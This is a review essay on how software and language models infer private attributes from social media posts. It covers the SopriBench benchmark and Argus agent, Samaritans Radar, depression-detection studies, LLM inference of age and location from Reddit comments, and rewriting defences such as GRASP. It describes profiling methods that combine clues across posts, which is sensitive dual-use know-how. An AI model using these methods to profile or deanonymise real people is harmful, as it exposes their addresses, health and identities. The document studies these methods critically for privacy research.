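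The change did not remove old coordinates, which were still available through the API when the researchers wrote. They reported the problem to Twitter. In June 2019 Twitter announced that it was removing exact locations from ordinary tweets but keeping them for pictures taken with the camera in its app. An attacker who starts from new tweets now has far fewer coordinates and must rely more on what people write and photograph.

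### Clues spread over several posts

In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much software can learn from clues in social media posts. A photo might show the name of a housing estate that exists in several cities. Weeks later, another photo might include a notice about management fees that names the district and suggests that the person who posted it lives there. Together, the two photos come close to revealing the person's address, even though neither shows it.

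Publishing real posts labeled with people's private details would expose those people, so the researchers created SopriBench, a benchmark of invented users. They first studied 318 real accounts on Instagram and Rednote, a Chinese lifestyle-sharing platform. Annotators recorded only general patterns, such as a ticket in the background or a station that keeps reappearing. A language model then invented 50 people with 28 attributes each, planned which attributes the posts would reveal, and wrote ten posts per person. An image model generated the pictures, and seven annotators corrected them. One invented user is a legal specialist in Hong Kong whose post about her commute shows a folder with the name of her old university on it.

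The 50 users leak 781 attributes. Of these, 8.0% appear openly in a post, 28.6% require some interpretation of a single post, and 63.4% require clues from several posts. The last share is 50.7% under the benchmark's separate difficulty ratings. By either measure, a user who checked each post on its own before publishing would miss at least half of the leaks.

Counting correct guesses would treat the right country and the right front door as equal successes. Peng and colleagues instead use a Privacy Exposure Score (PES):

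PES = Σ(g × s) / Σs

For each leaked attribute, g runs from 0 for a wrong or missing answer to 1 for the most specific correct one, and s is the attribute's sensitivity from 1 to 5. Suppose that a user's posts leak her home address, a health condition and her pet, and that each step from general to specific earns an equal part of g. Two programs examine her account:

| Attribute | s | Program A finds | g | Program B finds | g |
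|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home address | 4 | Correct city, the third of five levels | 0.6 | Exact address | 1 |
| Health condition | 4 | General type of illness | 0.5 | Exact condition | 1 |
| Pet | 1 | Species, breed and name | 1 | Nothing | 0 |

Program A scores (0.6 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 + 1 × 1) / (4 + 4 + 1) = 5.4 / 9 = 0.60, and Program B scores 8 / 9 = 0.89. B has exposed her far more, even though it got something right about only two of the attributes while A did so for all three. The result depends on the sensitivity ratings, which a language model assigned.

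The score also does not penalize a program for inventing a criminal record or an illness without evidence, because it covers only the attributes that the posts leak. Such inventions may be the errors that harm the person most.

The researchers' own AI agent, Argus, scored 0.55. It keeps a list of unproven guesses, looks for evidence for or against them, and returns to old guesses when a later post adds new information. The best of five other methods, a single agent with the same search and image tools but no such list, scored 0.44. Based on 50 users, the researchers estimate with 95% confidence that the gap lies between 0.07 and 0.15. The gap was wider for leaks spread over several posts, where Argus scored 0.56 and the other agent 0.39. A language model that read only the text, in one pass, scored 0.22 overall, so pictures accounted for much of the exposure.

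Checking the evidence made Argus more careful but also more dangerous. Without that step, it was at least partly right about 74% of the leaked attributes, compared with 71% for the full version, but its exposure score fell to 0.50 because its answers were vaguer or about less sensitive matters. The full version took only about nine minutes per user, so practical obscurity offers little protection, even without considering agents that search the whole web to name an anonymous author. Peng and colleagues plan to publish the invented users but to share parts of Argus only with researchers they have vetted.

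### What synthetic users can show

Testing on invented users puts no real person's address at risk. It also makes the comparison between Argus and the single agent fairly solid, because the researchers know every correct answer and which posts support it, and other teams can repeat the test. One reservation is that GPT-5.5, the language model that graded the answers, was also the main model inside Argus. However, human reviewers checked a sample of its grades, agreed with more than 90% of them and ranked the programs in the same order.

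The benchmark cannot show how common such leaks are among real people, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. The 63.4% figure describes a plan that a language model drew up for 50 fictional accounts. The patterns behind that plan came from accounts the researchers found by searching for terms such as "medical record", "boarding pass" and "coming out".

The score of 0.55 also does not carry over to real accounts. The annotators made sure that each planned clue was present and readable, and dropped attributes with too little evidence. Real people post borrowed jokes, old photos and pictures of other people's flats, and many of their attributes leave no usable trace, which should make them harder to profile. But a real account may also reveal more, because it can contain hundreds of posts, compared with ten in an invented one, and replies from friends.

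## Samaritans Radar and the detection of depression from tweets

Mao and colleagues treated a tweet about illness as a risk to its author, but others have searched for such tweets in order to help the people who wrote them. The best-known attempt, the app Samaritans Radar, ran on Twitter for nine days in autumn 2014 and looked for phrases on a fixed list. By then, researchers were already building statistical models meant to recognise depression even in people who don't mention it.

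### An app that watched for distress

Samaritans is a charity in the UK and Ireland whose volunteers answer calls from people in distress. According to Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter*, the charity knew of people who had tweeted about suicide, received no reply and later died by suicide. It wanted friends to have a second chance to see such tweets. On 29 October 2014 it launched Radar, which the digital agency Jam had built. The app worked as follows:

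1. A Twitter user signed up.
2. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone she followed for phrases such as "hate myself", "help me" and "need someone to talk to".
3. When it found one, it emailed her a link to the tweet and asked whether she was worried about it.
4. If she was, it sent her to the charity's advice on how to offer support.

The person who wrote the tweet never received any notice. By 2 November about 3,000 people had signed up and Radar was tracking 1.64 million accounts, according to Engadget's *Why Samaritans' app to spot depressed tweets does more harm than good* (2014). Each sign-up added an average of about 550 other accounts, without anyone asking their owners.

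At the launch, Samaritans cited a 2013 study that found an association between the rate of tweets from people judged to be at risk of suicide and suicide rates. This might help a health service decide where to send staff, but it does not show that a particular person who tweets "help me" is in danger. Joe Ferns, the charity's policy director, also argued that ignoring these conversations risked driving them underground.

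The charity did not think privacy was a problem, because Radar read only public tweets. In an email quoted in The Register's *Yes, Samaritans, the law does apply to you* (2014), it added that only the subscriber saw the alert, and that the subscriber could have seen the tweet anyway. This is a better argument than the usual "it was already public", because Radar alerted followers to tweets in their own feeds, whereas the broker in the pregnancy example gave an employer a guess it would not otherwise have had.

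But a public tweet may reach very few people. Responsible Data points out that someone with few followers who tweets while most of them are asleep can reasonably assume that hardly anyone will notice. Radar could pick out that tweet and deliver it the next morning, with a well-known charity's suggestion that its author might be struggling.

### Nine days of objections

TechRadar's *The Samaritans Radar debacle proved Twitter needs to better understand its users* observed that much of the resistance came from the people Radar was supposed to help. One former Samaritans volunteer asked readers to imagine that a stalker was among their followers. A stalker or an abusive former partner could follow a user and subscribe to Radar as easily as a friend could, and would then be alerted when that user was at their lowest.

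The technology writer Adrian Short started a petition, *Shut down Samaritans Radar* (2014), which gathered 1,253 supporters. He argued that people with mental health problems had built fragile support networks on Twitter, that some were already censoring themselves or leaving, and that some now felt less able to trust the charity's helpline. His evidence was what people had written under the app's hashtag, so it is unknown how many actually went quiet or decided not to call.

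Short also considered Radar worse than advertising based on people's interests, because an advertiser uses its guess to choose an ad, while Radar passed its guess on to people who might know the tweet's author and encouraged them to intervene.

People could opt out by asking the charity to put them on a "whitelist", which it had originally created for organisations that often tweeted the trigger phrases. But they had to know that Radar existed, and most of the 1.64 million probably did not.

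The alerts were also unreliable. A reporter at The Register set one off with a fake tweet. Digiday (2014) reproduced a joke by someone compiling a smooth jazz mixtape who thought he might "end it all" with a particular saxophonist. Digiday also repeated a claim, credited to The Register, that only 4% of the flagged tweets were genuine. That figure deserves caution because Samaritans said it did not look at the tweets, and checking them properly would have meant finding out how each author felt.

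On 4 November Ferns said that the charity had taken legal advice and was not legally responsible for the data passing through the app. He added that if it was responsible, exemptions would probably apply because "vital interests" were at stake. *Samaritans RADAR monitors tweets* (2014), by the European digital rights organisation EDRi, took the opposite view, arguing that the app's guesses were new personal data, of doubtful accuracy, which the people concerned had never agreed to share. The charity suspended Radar on 7 November and apologised a week later.

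Despite the criticism, others in the charity sector praised Samaritans for trying something new, according to Responsible Data. In *Samaritans Radar*, Basu and Jones (2015) raised the possibility that the app was the victim of a misguided privacy debate, and stressed that vulnerable people often do not seek help.

### The regulator's letter

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, wrote to the charity on 19 December 2014. *ICO* (2015), a post on the data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs, prints the letter in full.

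The regulator rejected the charity's claim that it was not responsible. Samaritans had decided what Radar was for and how it worked, and the app had stored users' account numbers, the flagged tweets and a count of how often it had flagged each person. Some of this was very likely health information, which the law protected more strongly. The charity replied that the people who posted the tweets had deliberately made this information public, but the regulator held that an organisation must still treat people fairly when it uses what they have published.

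The letter gives several reasons why Radar was probably unfair:

- People would not expect certain words in a tweet to trigger an email about them from a suicide prevention charity.
- An email from Samaritans carries weight, so readers would take the tweet more seriously than they would on Twitter, even if its author was perfectly well.
- If only 4% of the alerts were genuine, as the press had reported, the app was flagging many people needlessly.
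- Most or all of the people who had tested the app had some connection with the project, and many of them wanted it to succeed.

The regulator concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and was "unlikely to be compliant" with the law. It knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage, and in its letter it recommended a published privacy assessment for future projects rather than imposing a penalty. Samaritans closed the app permanently on 10 March 2015 and deleted its data. The charity's chief executive conceded in Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* (2015) that Radar "was not the right online tool". The charity then spent six months consulting the public about online support.

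The philosophers Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, use Radar to test a view they attribute to Judith Jarvis Thomson. On this view, someone who leaves a picture where others can hardly avoid seeing it has given up the right to keep it private, even if she left it there by accident. The same reasoning would seem to cover whatever people can infer from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody can give up a right unintentionally, so a person keeps a right over facts she did not know others could infer, if she would not have wanted those facts public.

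Their argument applies only partly to Radar. Someone who tweets "I hate myself" usually knows what a reader may conclude, though she may not expect software to scan her tweets. The argument is much stronger against a program that infers depression from the times she posts.

### Three ways to decide who is depressed

A program that predicts depression needs examples of people who are depressed and people who are not. There is no laboratory test for depression, so researchers have to choose a substitute. Three studies made different choices:

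| Study | Who counted as depressed | People in the study | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Choudhury and colleagues, 2013 | People with a high score on a questionnaire | 171 depressed, 305 not | Accuracy 70%, precision 0.74 |
| Reece and colleagues, 2017 | People who reported a clinical diagnosis and had a high questionnaire score | 105 depressed, 99 healthy | Better than family doctors' average |
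| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | People who repeatedly tweeted about being depressed | 1,776 depressed, 8,880 not | AUC 0.93 |

De Choudhury, Gamon and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Depression via Social Media*, paid online workers 90 cents each to fill in a standard depression questionnaire about the past week, with items such as "I had crying spells". They used a second one to screen out careless answers. Of the 1,583 participants, 637 agreed to share their Twitter accounts, and 476 met all the conditions for the study.

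The researchers then measured almost 200 features of these people's tweets. One was an "insomnia index", which compared how much someone posted between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m. with how much they posted during the day. Others covered negative emotion, mentions of antidepressants, and how closely the people a user talked to were connected with each other. The depressed group was less socially active, expressed more negative emotion and focused more on themselves. The researchers used this group's tweets from the year before the depression reportedly began, so that the model would predict the illness before its onset.

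A program that called everyone in this sample healthy would have been right 64% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% is only a small improvement. It is also puzzling that, according to the paper, all 476 people had reported a recent diagnosis of depression, including the 305 in the comparison group.

Reece, Reagan and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting the onset and course of mental illness with Twitter data*, found another weakness in the earlier study. The earlier study's participants had suffered at least two episodes within a year, so some of the tweets probably came from people who already knew they were ill. The predictors included words such as "antidepressants" and "hospitalization". A model that relies on such words may detect people who talk about their treatment and so have little need to be detected.

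Reece's team therefore asked participants for the date of their first diagnosis and used only the depressed group's tweets from before that date. Everyone in the healthy group said they had never been diagnosed with depression. The model could still tell the groups apart, and a second analysis suggested that signs of depression appeared several months before doctors diagnosed it.

The team treated each day of a person's tweets as a separate example and randomly split the examples into 70% for training and 30% for testing. If days from the same person fell into both parts, the model may have learned to recognise some individuals rather than signs of depression, which would inflate its test results.

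Reece and colleagues informally compared their model with family doctors, using a review of 118 studies. Without questionnaires, the doctors recognised 42% of depressed patients and correctly judged 81% of the others not to be depressed. The comparison is rough because the doctors saw ordinary patients, about 22% of whom were depressed, while the model had to separate people with a diagnosis from people selected for never having had one.

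Wu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Social Media for Early Detection of Depression in COVID-19 Patients*, searched 472 million tweets about the pandemic for people who said they had caught the virus. Without speaking to any of them, the researchers counted a person as depressed if, after infection, that person posted more than three tweets that mentioned depression close to a word like "I" or "my", and had posted none before. The depression terms ranged from "major depression disorder" to "miserable" and "hopeless".

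The model used up to 28 days of a person's tweets, all posted at least two weeks before the first of these depression tweets. One language model summarised each day's tweets, guided by another trained to recognise moods. The model achieved an AUC of 0.93, far better than the 0.70 of a simple model that counted types of words.

That result is impressive, but the model predicts who will tweet about being depressed, not who has depression. Some people who write that they feel hopeless are having a bad week, and some people with severe depression never mention it. The researchers checked 200 of the selected tweets by hand and judged 91% correct. This shows that the search found the statements it was meant to find, but not how many of the people who wrote them a doctor would have diagnosed.

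### Models that fail with patients

Many other studies have relied on what people say about themselves online. For example, in *Identifying Depression on Twitter*, Nadeem, Horn and colleagues (2016) studied 326 people who had tweeted a statement such as "I was diagnosed with depression" and 574 who had not. Their best model was 82% accurate. This method is popular partly because it costs little and produces large samples.

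*Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022) describes two problems with relying on people who announce a diagnosis. These people are not hiding their diagnosis, so they probably differ from the undiagnosed people whom a screening program is supposed to find. They are also likely to tweet about their illness in general, which makes them easy to recognise. Some researchers have tried to avoid this second problem by identifying people through a mental health forum and analysing only what they wrote elsewhere, but accuracy was substantially worse. The 2022 study's own predictions from tweets were also poor.

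In 2019, Sindhu Ernala and colleagues trained models on three kinds of online behaviour that researchers commonly treat as signs of mental illness, such as publicly reporting a diagnosis. Each model did well on new examples of the kind it had learned from, but the models performed poorly on patients whose condition clinicians had assessed. De Choudhury, who took part in the work, summarises it in *Employing Social Media to Improve Mental Health Outcomes* (2025).

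This undermines many of the accuracy figures in the field, including the 80–90% that *Methods in predictive techniques for mental health status on social media* (Chancellor and De Choudhury, 2020) reports as typical. Tweets may still contain useful signs of illness, and models trained on properly assessed patients might do better, but recruiting such patients is slow and expensive.

Cao, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Mental Illness Detection on Social Media*, reviewed 47 studies and found faults in their data and methods. Over 90% of the studies used English posts, and about 80% used non-random samples. Only 23% explicitly dealt with features of language such as negation, which distinguishes "I'm not depressed" from "I'm depressed".

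Newer language models handle negation well and would probably interpret the joke about the jazz mixtape correctly, which should reduce the silliest false alarms. They would not solve the problem Ernala's team found, because a model trained on posts by people who announce their diagnosis is still trained on the wrong group.

### Why most alerts would be wrong

Even a model that worked equally well on everyone would raise many false alarms, because most people are not depressed. Suppose 5% of the people it scans are depressed, and it catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 people, 50 are depressed and the model flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 who are not depressed. Of the 135 people it flags, only about 30% are depressed.

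In general, if p is the share of people who are depressed, r the model's recall and f the share of everyone else it wrongly flags, then:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

The next table shows how far precision falls from the studies' samples to the general public when r stays at 80%, f stays at 10% and only p changes.

| Group scanned | Share with the condition | Share of flagged people who have it |
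|---|---|---|
| Reece's sample | 51% | 89% |
| De Choudhury's sample | 36% | 82% |
| Wu's sample | 17% | 62% |
| General public, depression | 5% | 30% |
| General public, a rare crisis | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The 5% is realistic, since De Choudhury and colleagues cite yearly rates of major depression in North America of 3–5% for men and 8–10% for women. The last row is closer to Radar's purpose, because far fewer people are in immediate danger of suicide than are depressed.

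At Radar's scale of 1.64 million accounts, a model with these error rates would flag about 221,000 people as depressed, of whom about 156,000 would not be depressed.

Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the result is used. A flagged person is six times as likely to be depressed as someone picked at random. If only she saw the result, along with a link to a free questionnaire, a false alarm would take up a few minutes of her time. If the alert went to her followers, a false alarm would make acquaintances wonder about the mental state of someone who was well.

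Family doctors are not much better by this measure. With the rates in Reece's benchmark, only about 38% of the patients they judged depressed would actually have depression. But a doctor usually sees someone who has chosen to come, and can ask more questions before deciding.

Designers can also set a stricter threshold. If the model wrongly flagged only 2% of healthy people and still caught 80% of depressed ones, its precision would rise to 68%. In practice, though, a model with a stricter threshold also misses more depressed people.

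### Whether anyone should look

The argument for detection is that it could reach people who go without help. Reece and colleagues cite a survey of one large metropolitan area in which 45% of people with major depression had no diagnosis. Wu and colleagues note that stigma keeps people from seeking treatment, although depression is treatable and treatment works better when it starts early. Some of these people write about how they feel. If a friend misses the one tweet in which someone asks for help, a reminder could matter a great deal, and that benefit might justify a few awkward messages to people who are fine.

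Sarah Knowles, a health researcher interviewed in *Psychologists are mining social media posts for mental health research* (Reynolds, 2020), said she had never seen a convincing example of targeting an individual on social media that had helped that person. She thought such targeting could leave people feeling isolated or attacked, and that those who fear being labelled may stop using social media as an outlet for painful feelings.

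A study of mental health forums on Reddit by De Choudhury and a colleague gives some support to the worry that people will stop talking. It found that comments offering esteem and a sense of belonging were associated with a lower risk that the recipient would later express suicidal thoughts. The study compared similar groups of users but was not an experiment, so the comments may not have caused the whole difference. If they did help, an app that frightens people away from these conversations could do harm even when every alert is correct.

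A correct alert could harm the person it was about. A man whom Reynolds calls Martin talked about his illness on Twitter partly because some people in his life did not know about it, and he was terrified of losing his job. An alert to a follower who worked with him could have revealed the illness he was hiding. A research dataset can create a similar risk. Wu and colleagues left out usernames but released the tweets' ID numbers, and anyone with the ID of a tweet that is still online can find its author.

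Knowles also argues that the main problem is a shortage of care. She cites an estimate that 75% of people with mental health problems in England may not get the treatment they need, so identifying more of them would only lengthen waiting lists. This is a serious objection to a health service's plan to screen the public, but it is less persuasive against Radar, because friends can send a message even when treatment is unavailable.

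De Choudhury, who has spent over a decade building these models, lists further tensions. Ethics committees may not protect the people whose posts researchers study. Clinicians may be unable to tell why a model flagged someone. It is also unclear whether someone who receives a warning has a "duty to rescue" and must act on it. If the crisis is rare, that could mean intervening in a hundred lives to reach one person in danger. This question already matters in practice, since Reynolds reported in 2020 that Facebook was using an algorithm to detect suicidal posts in some countries.

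Some projects avoid singling out individuals or sending alerts about them. De Choudhury worked with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on a model that combined social media with health service, economic and other data to estimate weekly national suicide deaths. Official figures arrive one or two years late, so earlier estimates could help agencies decide where to spend money.

Other researchers obtain consent first. Since 2018 De Choudhury and clinicians at Northwell Health, an American hospital group, have recruited more than 350 patients with psychotic disorders who agreed to share their Facebook archives and medical records. The team's model learned how each patient posted in healthy periods and then searched for departures from that pattern. It detected 79% of relapses a month ahead, and 66% of its warnings were right. The patients already have a diagnosis and a clinician,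 so a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary conversation with someone who knows them.

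## Language models that guess age, income and location from comments

The teams that built depression models first had to find people whose condition they already knew. A large language model can guess a stranger's age, income or birthplace from their comments without such a group or new training for each attribute. It can draw on facts about dialects, school systems, salaries and traffic rules that it learned while being trained to predict text from much of the internet.

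### The Reddit test

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, tested nine models on real Reddit users. They took 520 random public profiles with 5,814 comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in forums where people were likely to reveal personal details. The test worked as follows:

1. The researchers read each profile and recorded whichever of eight attributes they could work out. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 for certainty and for difficulty.
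2. They could see which forum a comment came from, such as one about Houston, and could use a search engine for the hardest cases.
3. They kept the 1,066 answers with a certainty of at least 3.
4. They gave each model the comments without the forum names, and asked it to explain its reasoning and make three guesses per attribute.

GPT-4, the best model, matched the researchers' answer on its first guess 85.5% of the time, and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. Its first guesses were much better for some attributes than for others:

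| Attribute | First guess right |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one of the paper's examples, which the team invented but modelled on real comments, a commenter complains about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". In a hook turn, a driver who wants to turn right pulls over to the left and waits for the traffic to clear. Melbourne is known for this rule, and GPT-4 named the city from that single clue. Cyclists make similar turns elsewhere, so the clue is strong but not conclusive. A reader who had never driven in Melbourne would probably miss it, and the commenter had no reason to think it would indicate where they lived.

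The researchers spent about 112 hours on their answers. They estimate that a model does the same work 240 times faster, in about half an hour, at a hundredth of the cost. This removes much of the effort that practical obscurity depends on.

### What the 85% measures

GPT-4's 85.5% score covers only the 1,066 attributes that the researchers were confident about, or 26% of the 4,160 attributes for the 520 users (eight each). It is therefore not the share of facts about a person that GPT-4 can find, and it does not measure how often the model would invent an answer when the comments held no real clue. About a quarter of the answers the researchers first recorded were also at the easiest level, which consists largely of facts that people had stated outright and that did not need to be inferred.

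The researchers also guessed the answers themselves instead of asking the Reddit users, so the test measures how well the models agree with careful readers. If the researchers and GPT-4 both wrongly assumed that an enthusiastic gamer was a young man, the test would count GPT-4's answer as correct. Most of the researchers' answers are probably right, because they had more information than the models and discarded the answers they were least certain about. They needed the forum name for 51 of their answers, and GPT-4 worked out many of these from the comments alone.

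General models do not always beat specialised ones. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Simón and Wilson (2026) compared GPT-4o with a smaller model they had trained on labelled Reddit posts. The trained model put 66% of users in the right age group and GPT-4o 41%, though they tested GPT-4o on just 100 posts. GPT-4o did slightly better on gender, at 76% to 72%. They chose GPT-4o anyway because it could guess attributes they had no training data for and could explain its answers.

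Much simpler programs can detect some of the same signals. In *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), Agarwalla and Sayer turned Reddit comments into lists of numbers and trained basic classifiers on them. The classifiers did better than always guessing the most common group for gender, age and country, and, by a smaller margin, for personality. Introversion was harder to detect in a forum for teenagers, where people wrote short, slangy replies, than in a political forum, where they argued at length. The language therefore contains the information, and a general language model mainly reduces the work of extracting it.

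### From a username alone

Staab's team had to collect the comments and paste them in. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave web-browsing models only a username on X. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 for the age, gender, social class and politics of 1,384 people who had reported these facts in a 2018 survey. The team could therefore check the models' guesses against people's own answers, which the Reddit test lacked.

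Both models were right more than half the time on every attribute, except for o3 on politics. The categories were very broad, which made correct guesses easier. One age group ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the survey was 33, so a program that always chose that group would probably have been right about most people. The researchers also merged lower-middle, middle and upper-middle class into one category, and everyone between "strongly liberal" and "strongly conservative" into another.

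The team also created 48 artificial accounts, of which X suspended 21. A suspended account shows only a name and a picture, but the models guessed gender and politics about as accurately for these accounts as for the working ones. They may therefore have relied heavily on first names and faces, though so few accounts provide only weak evidence of this.

The study matters more for showing how easily people can get these inferences than for showing how accurate they are. Twitter's API restrictions ended the website that had listed any user's interests, but a language model that can browse the web doesn't need the API. None of the three models that could read X profiles refused the request, so an employer no longer needs a programmer to infer an applicant's politics.

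### Newer models and a formal teenager

Later tests do not show a steady rise from GPT-4's 85.5%, mainly because they use different material. In *GRASP* (2026), Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh had GLM-5, a Chinese model from 2026, guess attributes from artificial comments. It guessed 62% of them correctly in the main set and 78% in a set with less direct clues. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) tested four models on 50 tweets per person and found that Gemini guessed occupations best. GPT-4o and DeepSeek did about equally well on broad job groups, but worse on narrower ones.

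*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested whether six models could match three short exam answers to their writers. The exam question was "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 45-year-old man wrote about hockey tickets, a 28-year-old woman listed her comforts, and a 17-year-old boy wrote formally about the many interpretations of happiness. Guessing would get a third of the matches right on average.

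| Model | Matches right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

The weaker models treated formal writing as a sign of age. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults 90% of the time. When Lee removed the three options and asked for the boy's age, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came within three years in a third of its attempts, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 26%. Much of the models' success at matching had come from ruling out the alternatives.

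Adding context to the prompt could raise or lower a model's score. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 63% to 84% with a one-sentence reminder that writers adapt to their audience. Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69% when the prompt mentioned that the answers came from a community-college exam, perhaps because this introduced assumptions about who attends such colleges.

These percentages are not general error rates, because Lee chose the three texts for running against stereotype. Lee also did not test how well people do at the same task and is still seeking the writers' consent to use their answers. Stronger models have since come out. But the test isolates a mistake that can go unnoticed in larger studies. If most formal writers in a sample are older, a model that assumes formal writers are older will score well, and its errors will fall on the people who don't fit the stereotype.

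Users would also struggle to spot these models' errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o, stated confidence was slightly higher when the answer was wrong. The models' explanations were no better a guide to accuracy. After Lee revealed the right answers, 68 of DeepSeek V4's 114 explanations mentioned stereotyping, far more than any other model's, although DeepSeek V4 was the least accurate of the six.

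### Tracing a guess to particular posts

If a model's own account of its reasoning is unreliable, another way to find out which posts gave someone away is to remove them and ask again. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, built a system that makes this possible:

1. It stores each post separately and has GPT-4o pick out people, places, jobs, habits and the connections between them.
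2. It links these into a network, in which every item keeps a reference to the post it came from.
3. For each attribute, it retrieves the relevant part of the network and asks GPT-4o for a guess that cites particular items.
4. It follows the references back to the original posts.

In one example, an artificial user never mentioned their income, but the system guessed that it was low from separate posts about budgeting, part-time work and being a student. When the researchers deleted the posts the system had cited and rebuilt the network, the guess changed to medium. The guess stayed at low when they deleted the same number of random posts instead.

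The researchers also tested GraphProfiler on 208 real Reddit users, who had written 93,591 comments in total. The users had stated their age and sex in the short tags beside their names, and the researchers removed comments that gave either fact away directly. GraphProfiler was right 84.6% of the time. Pasting a user's comments into the model, as Staab's team did, was more accurate at 92.1%, but seven users had written too much for the model to read at once. For a typical guess, GraphProfiler cited only about 3% of a person's comments.

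To test whether the cited comments mattered, the researchers chose 30 of these users whose attributes the system had guessed correctly. The system was right 73.3% of the time after they removed the cited comments, compared with 88.3% after they removed the same number of random comments instead. If each user contributed an age and a sex, the difference is nine guesses out of 60.

Deleting a few random comments also lowered the score by almost 12 points, although it should barely affect someone's profile. Some of the fall in both groups may therefore come from rebuilding the network, which can change the answer by itself. The 15-point gap between the groups is better evidence that the cited comments mattered.

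The 73.3% figure is discouraging for someone who wants to hide an attribute. Most of these users remained exposed even after deleting the posts that the system had identified, because other posts contained similar clues. Khan and colleagues suggest that users check their posts, rewrite them and check again, but a stalker could use the same tool to find the revealing posts.

### Whether people see it coming

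Few people have a tool like GraphProfiler, so most rely on their own judgment. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) asked 240 American adults to read four short comments each and rate how likely it was that a language model could infer each of eight attributes. The participants did not know that every comment revealed one attribute.

Participants recognised the exposed attribute 48% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 40%, because two of the five possible answers counted as a yes. Participants did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. People who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely used them. Participants also expected inferences that the comments did not support, so their problem was more in judging what a comment revealed than in a lack of suspicion.

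The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded half the time with the same simple instructions. Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details from messages to chatbots, succeeded on at most 24% of the comments in which it found anything to remove, though its makers did not design it to prevent inference.

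In one comment, a taxi driver who had turned 30 said people now "respected me driving them around more." A participant changed this to being taken more seriously when giving people rides, which kept the clue to the driver's job, while ChatGPT removed the driving. A participant did better than ChatGPT on a comment about a haunted palace in Munich. ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still guessed the city. The participant changed the comment to a local ghost story about an executed man.

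About 60% of the rewrites the researchers analysed involved paraphrasing, which was the least effective strategy. Vagueness, more general terms and deletion all worked better. The researchers deliberately included many successful rewrites in this sample, so the results show which strategies worked better than others, but not how often each would work in general.

The participants were protecting invented people, and might have tried harder to protect their own information. Even so, the survey by Wang and colleagues supports the objection that people cannot consent to inferences they do not foresee.

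### Rewriting with a model

The oldest automatic defence removes names, places, dates and numbers. Staab and colleagues ran a Microsoft tool over their Reddit comments to remove every location it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names taken out. The tool worked best on facts people had stated directly and did little against the hardest clues, such as local slang.

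A stronger method uses two models. One guesses the author's attributes, and the other edits the text to remove whatever led to the guess. They repeat this until the first model can no longer guess the attributes or they reach a limit. The user can run both models on a commercial service, but must then send the private text to another company. Small models on the user's own computer avoid this, though *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that they can badly damage the text.

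Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained a small model, GRASP, to do this work on the user's device. During training it writes several versions of a comment, and each version earns a reward R:

P = 0.7 × (1 − k/n) + 0.3 × (1 − c)

R = 0.9 × P + 0.1 × U

Here n is the number of attributes to hide, k is how many of them an attacking model still guesses with confidence, c is its average confidence in those guesses, and U is the usefulness of the new text, from 0 to 1. If the attacking model makes no confident guesses, P is 1. A text scores −1 if U is below 0.55 or if its length is less than half or more than twice that of the original.

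Suppose a comment reveals that its author is a nurse in Leeds. One rewritten version hides the job but leaves the attacker 60% confident about the city. Its usefulness is 0.9 and its privacy score, P, is 0.47, which gives a reward of 0.51. Another version hides both facts but is much blander. Its usefulness is 0.6 and its reward is 0.96. GRASP learns to write the second kind because the formula gives privacy nine times the weight of usefulness.

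One variant of the training penalised the model only when the attacker guessed correctly. The model learned to disguise the clues just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still recognise them. When the training penalised the model for every confident guess, right or wrong, the model had to remove the clues.

The table gives the results on the main set of artificial comments. GLM-5 made the guesses and also judged how much of the original meaning survived, on a scale from 0 to 1:

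| Version of the comments | Attributes guessed correctly | Meaning kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 61% | 0.94 |
| Rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
| Rewritten by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 0.75 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 |

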